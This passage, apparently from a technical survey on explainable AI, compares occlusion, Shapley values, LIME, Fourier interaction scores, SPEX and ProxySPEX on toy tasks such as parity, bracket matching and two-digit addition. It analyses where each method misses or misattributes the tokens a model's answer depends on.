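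On a balanced string, by contrast, occlusion does not reveal the shortcut. Flipping any bracket makes the counts unequal, so every bracket gets the right score even if the model only compares counts. An experimenter who tested only balanced strings would find perfect agreement with the key and could wrongly conclude that the model had learned the rule.

Huang and colleagues first trained models to separate valid strings from invalid ones, using a published method for making the invalid examples hard. The models still learned shortcuts on the bracket languages, so the final experiments used only valid strings.

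Others change the architecture to make the program easier to extract. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) build a transformer in which attention learns to copy single values from one position to another and each small feed-forward unit usually combines only two numbers. After training, they fit a formula to each unit and assemble the formulas into Python code. In one example, they recover the XOR of the last two bits. Such a model is good for testing occlusion because its program is known, but what it learns is weaker evidence about ordinary transformers.

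### Testing an explanation of a bracket classifier

Researchers can also propose an explanation of a trained model and test it by resampling. One group did this for a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The model was 99.99 percent accurate on random strings.

According to the group, the model works from right to left. At each position it computes the share of opening brackets from there to the end of the string. It then checks whether the whole string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and whether opening brackets outnumber closing ones in any of these final stretches. Two attention heads carry the result of the first check to the position where the model produces its answer, and a third head carries the result of the second.

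If this is right, the output of either of the first two heads should be interchangeable between any two strings with the same result on the first check. The researchers made such swaps for all three heads at once, replaced everything else with activity from random strings, and measured how much worse the model became. A score of 100 percent means no loss of performance, and 0 percent means the model did about as badly as shuffled answers.

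The explanation scored 88 percent. Adding that the first check also tests whether the string starts with an opening bracket raised the score to 93 percent. A more detailed version, which also specified how the heads get their information, scored 72 percent. In that version the model classified 82 percent of strings correctly, but shuffled answers would get 61 percent, so its accuracy was only about halfway between that baseline and the original model's accuracy.

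The first version reached 88 percent with the wrong feature, so a high score can mislead. Whether a string has equal counts, and whether it has equal counts and a correct first bracket, usually have the same answer, so swaps based on one feature are mostly correct for the other. The researchers acknowledge that their test penalizes such near misses only lightly. Near misses matter for occlusion because a changed input may be one of the strings on which two similar features differ.

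The resampling test is good evidence that the model does something close to the bracket rule. Even without that test, running the model on a string and each of its single flips shows directly whether the key for the necessary tokens applies to that string. This takes 41 runs for 40 brackets. Knowing the algorithm is more useful for relevant tokens, where there are too many combinations to try.

### Should the key come from the data?

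Some researchers reject the idea that an explanation should match what the model uses. Wilming and colleagues (2022, 2023) argue that an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the answer. Their main concern is suppressor variables, inputs that are not associated with the answer but help a model cancel noise in another input.

A two-digit task shows the problem. The label is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The second digit is random noise from 0 to 8, and the first digit is the label plus the noise. A model that subtracts the second digit from the first is therefore always right: 54 has label 1, and 44 has label 0. The second digit is independent of the label, and the first determines it only when it is 0 or 9, so a model that reads just the first digit can be right 56 percent of the time.

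Replacing the 4 in 54 with 5 gives 55, whose label is 0, so occlusion flags the second digit as well as the first. This is correct under the rule, since both digits are necessary, but the second digit is a false positive under the statistical standard.

The case for the statistical standard is that people often read explanations as information about the world. For example, if a medical model subtracts background noise from a measurement, a doctor who sees the noise channel highlighted may think the noise is a sign of disease.

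However, the model does use the second digit, and anyone who wants to know what would change its answer, or how it will fail if that digit is misread, needs to know this. A key based on association can also mark an input as important when the model ignores it. In the AND task where the two bits always agree, the second bit is perfectly associated with the label, but the model that reads only the first bit never uses it. The doctor's mistake is a reason to explain what an occlusion score means, but the key should still count a true statement about the model as true.

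XAI-TRIS, a set of image benchmarks from 2023 by Clark, Wilming and Haufe, applies the statistical view to harder tasks and focuses on false positives. In its XOR task, every image contains two small shapes, each added to or subtracted from the background, and the class depends on whether the shapes have the same sign. The answer key marks the pixels of both shapes. In some versions, neighbouring background pixels are correlated, so pixels outside the shapes can act as suppressors. Across the benchmark, popular attribution methods often did no better than random scores or simple edge detection. Some of these poor results may reflect real failures, but a method also scores lower when it correctly reports that a model uses background pixels.

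The XOR task makes the statistical standard harder to state. As with XOR on two fair bits, neither shape alone is associated with the class, so a standard based on one input at a time would classify both as unimportant. The benchmark therefore has to count joint association, where an input becomes informative once another is known. But the second digit in the noise task is also informative in this sense, because together with the first it determines the label. The two tasks differ in how the data are generated. In the XOR task, the class determines how the shapes' signs combine, while in the noise task the second digit is drawn without regard to the label.

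When the tokens are independent and every value can occur, as with random bits, the two approaches largely agree. A token is then useful under the rule exactly when it is associated with the answer given all the other tokens. The approaches disagree when the data leave out some combinations of tokens, and a trained model is also most likely to depart from the rule on those missing combinations.

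## Methods that change several tokens at once

Occlusion gives a score of zero to tokens that can affect the answer only when changed together, like the four digits of 99 + 99 when the target is the leading 1. The obvious remedy is to change several tokens in the same run. A long input has too many combinations to try, so most of these methods report averages, which introduces other errors.

### Shapley values, Banzhaf values and LIME

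We write v(S) for the output when the tokens in a set S keep their values and all others are replaced. Adding token i to S changes the output by v(S with i) − v(S). Occlusion measures this change once, with S containing every token except i. Shapley and Banzhaf values both average the change over all sets that don't contain i, but they weight the sets differently from each other.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the 1950s for dividing a joint gain among players. Start with every token replaced and put the original tokens back one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of token i is the average change in the output when i goes back in. With n tokens and |S| for the size of S, this is

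Shapley value of i = sum over S of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The values of all the tokens add up to the difference between the output on the original input and the output with every token replaced. The Banzhaf value weights all 2^(n−1) sets equally.

LIME, a popular explanation method from 2016, replaces random groups of tokens, fits a linear formula to the outputs, and uses each token's coefficient as its score. It normally gives more weight to altered inputs that are close to the original. If it weights all inputs equally and fits the formula by ordinary least squares, the coefficients are the Banzhaf values. If nearly all the weight goes to inputs with at most one change, the coefficients approach the occlusion scores.

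The table shows the results of these methods on parity and on 99 + 99, with 0 as the replacement. For parity, the output is the probability of "odd", and for the sum, it is 1 if the leading digit is 1 and 0 otherwise.

| Input | Occlusion | Shapley | Banzhaf, or LIME with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10110 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | ⅓, 0, ⅓, ⅓, 0 | all 0 |
| 11110 | −1, −1, −1, −1, 0 | all 0 | all 0 |
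| 99 + 99, each tens digit | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 99 + 99, each units digit | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

In 99 + 99, the leading 1 of the sum appears once both tens digits, or one tens digit and both units digits, have been restored. Each tens digit completes such a set in 8 of the 24 possible orders and each units digit in 4, so their Shapley values are 1/3 and 1/6. Replacing missing digits with random digits lowers these values to 0.231 and 0.021. All four scores are still positive, but a threshold could easily exclude the units digits.

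On parity, Shapley values fail half the time, when the number of 1s is even. All the 1s in a string play the same part, so they share equally the difference between the output on the string and the output on a string of zeros. If the number of 1s is even, both outputs are "even", so every bit gets zero. Banzhaf values fail whenever the string has two or more 1s. Restoring a 1 raises the probability of "odd" if an even number of other 1s are present and lowers it if an odd number are. In these strings the two cases are equally common, so the effects cancel, and LIME with equal weights therefore also gives every bit zero.

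Random replacement prevents the cancellation. Let the output be 1 for one answer and −1 for the other. The average output is 0 while any bit is random, so only restoring the last bit changes it. Each bit is last in 1/n of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/n or −1/n, depending on the answer. For the Banzhaf value, restoring a bit changes the average for only one of the 2^(n−1) sets of other bits, the set that contains them all, so the score is 2^(−(n−1)) or its negative. With 20 bits, the Shapley value has a size of 0.05 and the Banzhaf value about 0.000002.

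Exact Shapley values with random replacement find every bit of a parity string. Estimating them takes many runs, whereas testing a bit by flipping it takes one. Each draw compares the outputs with and without a bit's true value, which differ by 2, −2 or 0. On an n-bit string, it takes about 18n² draws per bit for the average difference to lie three standard errors from zero, or 7,200 draws per bit when n is 20.

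Occlusion and the averaging methods therefore tend to fail on opposite cases. Occlusion starts from the full input, so it works well when the answer needs every token and badly when some tokens can stand in for others. The averages include many inputs with most tokens missing. On those inputs, removing a token that was redundant in the full input can change the answer, but if the rule needs every token, removing one more changes the output little or not at all. On a majority vote over 11111, for example, occlusion gives every bit zero, while Shapley values with 0 as the replacement give each bit 1/5.

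### Nonzero scores for irrelevant tokens

Averaging can also lower precision. For example, the 5 in 40 + 35 is irrelevant to the tens digit of the sum. Suppose the output is 1 if the tens digit is 7, and missing digits are random. If only the 4 and the 3 are present, the two random units digits avoid a carry 55 percent of the time. Restoring the 5 lowers this to 50 percent. Adding the 5 to any other set of digits changes nothing, so its Shapley value is −1/240. This is much smaller in magnitude than the 0's value of 0.16, but exhaustive occlusion gives the 5 exactly zero.

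Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that such errors can be serious. One of their examples is a rule on three bits that outputs the second bit if the first is 1 and the third bit if the first is 0. On 101 the answer is 0, and the first two bits are the only minimal sufficient set, so the third is irrelevant. Yet with random replacement the third bit gets a Shapley value of 1/8, while the first two get −1/4 and −3/8. On 111, where the answer is 1, the first bit is relevant but its Shapley value is zero, because restoring it raises the average output when only the second bit is present and lowers it by the same amount when only the third is present.

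They then checked all 65,536 rules on four bits, each on all 16 inputs.

| Problem, on at least one input | Rules affected |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant bit has a nonzero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant bit has a larger score, ignoring sign, than a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant bit has a score of zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant bit has a nonzero score while a relevant bit has zero | 3.96% |

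The first figure sounds worse than it is, because a rule counts if a single bit on one of its 16 inputs has any nonzero score. The second is more serious, because people mostly use these scores to rank features. In over 1,500 of the roughly one million cases, every irrelevant bit ranked above every relevant one.

One such rule outputs 0 only on 0000, 0011 and 0101. On 0001 the answer is 1, and it stays 1 if the first bit changes. Flipping any one of the other three bits changes the answer to 0, so all three are necessary. Exhaustive occlusion correctly identifies these three bits as necessary and the first as irrelevant. But the Shapley values are −0.172 for the irrelevant first bit and 0.120 for each of the others.

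The problems also appeared in decision trees trained on six public data sets with 6 to 10 yes-or-no features. The share of inputs on which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one ranged from 3.1 to 59.4 percent. SHAP, the usual software for estimating Shapley values, added further errors. It ranked the features in the same order as the exact values on only 3.53 percent of 3,200 inputs.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that rules with these problems exist for any number of features above a minimum of two or three. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extends the counterexamples to features with more than two values and classifiers with more than two classes.

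### Do the counterexamples refute Shapley values?

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the critics are testing for a property the method doesn't guarantee. The method guarantees a score of zero for a token that makes no difference to v(S) for any set S. With random replacement, every token that isn't useful meets this condition. The third bit in the rule above is useful, because it determines the answer whenever the first bit is 0. Its score of 1/8 on 101 is also a correct average. Someone who knew only that the third bit was 1 should raise their estimate of the chance that the answer is 1 from 1/2 to 3/4, even though that information is worthless once the full input is known.

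On this view, a Shapley value measures how a token moves the expected output while the rest of the input is partly unknown, whereas relevance concerns which tokens fix the answer once the values are known. The critics' own analysis also shows that once the tokens in S are sufficient to fix the answer, adding another changes nothing, so nonzero scores come entirely from sets that don't yet fix it. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, conclude that some sets of features should not count as coalitions.

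The reply answers the claim that the formula is inconsistent, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which tokens an answer depends on, since a nonzero Shapley value may reflect inputs quite unlike the one they asked about. The zeros are harder to defend, because changing any single 1 in 11110 can reverse the answer, and a reader who sees four Shapley values of zero will almost certainly conclude that it can't.

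Choosing a fixed replacement instead of a random one doesn't solve the problem. For the input 101 in the three-bit rule, replacing bits with 0 gives them scores of −1/2, 0 and 1/2. The irrelevant third bit now has a larger score than before, and the necessary second bit has a score of 0 because its value was already 0.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still call the use of Shapley values a prime example of a provable lack of rigour. But *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps the averaging used in Shapley values and adopts a logic-based definition of what is averaged, which is meant to remove all the earlier flaws.

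A simple way to get this effect is to set v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. An irrelevant token never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so it scores zero, while every relevant token gets a positive score. On parity, each bit gets 1/n however many 1s the input has. On 99 + 99, the scores are again 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Replacing tokens with 0 gave the same scores because 0 is the digit least likely to produce a leading 1, so a set that produces one with zeros elsewhere will produce one with any digits.

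Checking whether S is sufficient is computationally hard because the answer depends on every possible value of the missing tokens, not on an average that a program can estimate by sampling. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* describes a class of logic circuits for which a computer can find exact Shapley values efficiently, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. A corrected score that was zero only for irrelevant features would also decide relevance, so it couldn't be computed efficiently unless P = NP. This isn't an obstacle on short inputs, where the experimenter can record every output.

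### Interaction scores

A single score per token can't say how tokens combine, whatever the averaging. Interaction methods give scores to groups of tokens as well. Many start from the Fourier expansion, which rewrites the outputs for all sets of kept tokens as a sum with one term for each group T:

v(S) = sum over T of (−1)^|S∩T| × F(T).

Here |S∩T| is the number of tokens in T that are kept, and the coefficient F(T) measures how strongly the output depends on whether this number is even or odd. The coefficients come from the outputs by averaging:

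F(T) = average over S of (−1)^|S∩T| × v(S).

The order of a term is the number of tokens in T. Two-input gates are enough to show what the terms mean. The table uses the input 11, with 0 as the replacement.

| Rule | F for each single token | F for the pair | Occlusion score | Shapley and Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| OR | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| XOR | 0 | −1/2 | −1 | 0 |

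Shapley and Banzhaf values can't distinguish AND from OR here, but the pair term can. The expansion also explains why the methods fail on different rules:

Banzhaf value of i = −2 × F({i})

Shapley value of i = −2 × sum of F(T)/|T| over the groups T of odd size that contain i

occlusion score of i = 2 × sum of (−1)^|T| × F(T) over all groups T that contain i.

Banzhaf values depend only on the single-token terms of the expansion, and Shapley values depend only on terms with an odd number of tokens. Occlusion uses all the terms, but with alternating signs, so they can cancel. For OR, the single-token term and the pair term are equal, so they cancel, which is how overdetermination appears in the expansion.

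A fourth score, called influence, sums the squares F(T)² over the groups that contain i. Squares can't cancel, so influence is positive for both tokens under all three rules. But irrelevant tokens can still have positive influence, since it is positive whenever token i changes the output for any set of kept tokens. In the three-bit rule on 101, the irrelevant third bit has positive influence because keeping it alone gives 001, whose answer is 1.

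The expansion of parity has just one term when the replacement is 0 and the two answers are coded as 1 and −1. If K is the set of 1s in the string, v(S) is 1 when S contains an even number of them and −1 otherwise, so F(K) = 1 and every other coefficient is zero. The order of the single term is the number of 1s, which is 3 for 10110 and about 50 for a random 100-bit string.

### SPEX

An input of n tokens has 2^n Fourier terms, too many to estimate separately. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) expect that in language models only a few of these terms are large, and that those have low order. Their method, *SPEX*, relies on both properties and works in three steps, replacing groups of words or sentences with a placeholder.

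1. It runs the model on 256 carefully patterned masks, where a mask specifies which tokens to replace. The pattern divides all the Fourier terms into 256 groups, and the outputs reveal the sum of each group. Because few terms are large, many groups contain only one large term. The method then repeats the 256 masks with certain tokens switched between kept and replaced. This reverses the sign of every term that contains an odd number of the switched tokens. It does all of this for three different groupings.
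2. It identifies the large term in a group from the pattern of sign reversals. The switches follow an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communication, so smaller terms can disturb some of the signs without spoiling the result. After finding a term, the method subtracts it from the other groupings, which can expose further terms, and it continues until it finds no more.
3. It uses the resulting short formula to list the important groups of tokens or to compute other scores.

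Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions about text passages. They masked each example in 10,000 random ways and measured how much of the variation in the model's output SPEX's formula predicted. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20 percent better than methods that score tokens separately. On HotpotQA, where people have marked the sentences that each answer requires, SPEX recovered more of these sentences than two interaction methods that list every group of up to three sentences. In one example of 128 sentences, its strongest group of three consisted of the three marked sentences.

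Another example is "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX attributes the positive effect to the two words together. Kang and colleagues also changed the trolley problem so that the trolley heads away from the people. GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, gave the wrong answer 92.1 percent of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". This fits the idea that the model was recalling the original puzzle, though one example can't establish that.

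A random mask hides about half the tokens, so the prediction test mostly measures accuracy on heavily damaged text. This is a drawback for studying dependence, because a formula could do well on such text and still be wrong about what happens when one or two words of the original change.

Parity has only one large term, but the term's order is the number of 1s in the input, which can be too high. Kang and colleagues set the code to handle terms of order up to about 5. That is enough for 10110, which has three 1s, but only about 2 percent of random 20-bit strings have five or fewer. A stronger code could find higher-order terms but would need more runs. Ordinary occlusion with 0 as the replacement identifies the tokens in parity's single term in n runs, but it can't confirm that no other terms exist.

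### ProxySPEX

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for an input of 100 tokens. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this number in *ProxySPEX* by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when a group of tokens has a large term, smaller groups within it do too. For instance, if "never", "fails" and "impress" interact as a group of three, some of the pairs among them should also have large terms.

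1. Replace random sets of tokens and record the model's output for each.
2. Train gradient boosted trees to predict the output from the mask. These are small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the ones before it.
3. Calculate the Fourier terms of the trees exactly, which requires no more runs of the language model, and keep the largest. About 200 terms were usually enough.
4. If it improves the predictions, estimate the sizes of these terms again from the recorded outputs.

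ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth as many runs. Total time fell by less, about threefold for a small text classifier and fivefold for a model that matches images with captions. Across four data sets, ProxySPEX predicted outputs about 15 to 25 percent better than a linear formula with one coefficient per token.

Butler and colleagues tested the assumption by taking each of the largest terms, leaving out each of its tokens in turn, and measuring what share of the resulting groups were also among the largest. On 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, the share was consistently above 80 percent. But they found these terms with SPEX, adding runs until its formula explained more than 90 percent of the variation. The result therefore covers only functions that SPEX can reconstruct, which would exclude one dominated by a single high-order term.

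Parity violates the assumption completely. With outputs of 1 and −1, its one term has no smaller terms beneath it, so the share is zero. A decision tree chooses each split by how much it immediately improves the predictions, but on parity, knowing whether one token is present doesn't help until all the other 1s are known too. Every first split therefore looks equally useless, apart from chance patterns in the sample. Butler and colleagues confirmed that the trees do badly on an artificial function made of ten random terms of order 5, with no lower-order terms, although they beat the alternatives on a hierarchical function.

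This limits what ProxySPEX can be expected to do on rule-based tasks such as parity, where a single bit carries no information about the answer. It is little reason to avoid using ProxySPEX on film reviews, because a single word usually carries some sentiment of its own.

### Removing, restoring and removing again

Noising and denoising are simpler procedures that fall between single occlusion and a full interaction analysis. Researchers use them mainly on the internal components of networks. In noising, they run the model on a normal input and replace one component's activity with its activity on another input. In denoising, they run the model on the other input and restore one component's activity to its value on the normal input. Mueller recommended combining the two tests because noising detects the active inputs of an AND gate and denoising detects those of an OR gate. If the inputs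 add up independently, both tests have an effect.

For tokens, noising is occlusion and denoising is insertion. Using both takes about 2n runs for n tokens, but neither detects that the digits of 99 + 99 affect the hundreds digit of the sum. That digit stays 1 when any single 9 is replaced with 0, because the sum is still at least 108, and it stays 0 when a single 9 is restored in 00 + 00, because the sum is at most 90.

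Conditional co-ablation can detect some of these cases by disabling one component and testing the others while it stays disabled. The same idea works on 99 + 99. If we first set one of the tens digits to 0, the sum is 09 + 99 = 108, which still has a leading 1. Setting any of the other three digits to 0 then brings the sum below 100, so seven runs are enough to find all four relevant digits. Starting from a units digit works less well. In 90 + 99 = 189, each tens digit is necessary, but setting the other units digit to 0 gives 180, which still has a leading 1, so this run doesn't show that the digit matters.

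To keep this procedure's precision at 1, the first change must leave the answer unchanged. If a second change then alters the answer, either the second token is necessary by itself, or the two tokens form a minimal contrastive reason and are both relevant. If the first change had already altered the answer, the second might only show what matters on a different input. On parity, every first flip changes the answer, so the second step never applies.

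Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to groups of 96 attention heads in a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by disabling random sets of heads and measuring the model's accuracy on history questions. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, were much stronger in the last layers than in the first. The model stayed more accurate when they chose which heads to remove using the interaction terms than when they scored each head separately. This is good evidence that ablating heads one at a time misses something, but redundancy among heads doesn't establish redundancy among input tokens, as the addition models showed.

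### The cost of larger groups

Testing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 runs if each token has one alternative value, and testing every subset takes about 2^n.

| Tokens | One at a time | All pairs | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | about 10^30 |

When both tokens are digits, trying 0 and 9 in each place takes up to four runs per pair. For 100 tokens with one alternative each, testing all pairs takes about as many runs as ProxySPEX at its most thorough setting, which uses roughly 5,300. Testing all pairs measures the exact effect of every two-token change to the original input, while ProxySPEX approximates the effects of much larger changes.

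In 99 + 99, setting any two digits to 0 removes the leading 1 from the sum, unless both are units digits. Each of the four digits therefore belongs to at least one pair that removes it, so testing pairs is enough for this sum. Pairs aren't enough for a majority vote on 11111, because overturning it takes three flips.

In bracket matching, each additional run yields less as more brackets are flipped together. For strings of eight brackets, flipping one bracket can change the verdict on 70 of the 256 strings, or 27 percent. Allowing up to two flips raises this to 158 strings, or 62 percent, but takes 28 more runs per string. Allowing up to three raises it to 226, or 88 percent, and takes another 56 runs. At length 20, one flip can change the verdict on about 10 percent of strings, and adding all 190 pairs raises this only to 27 percent.
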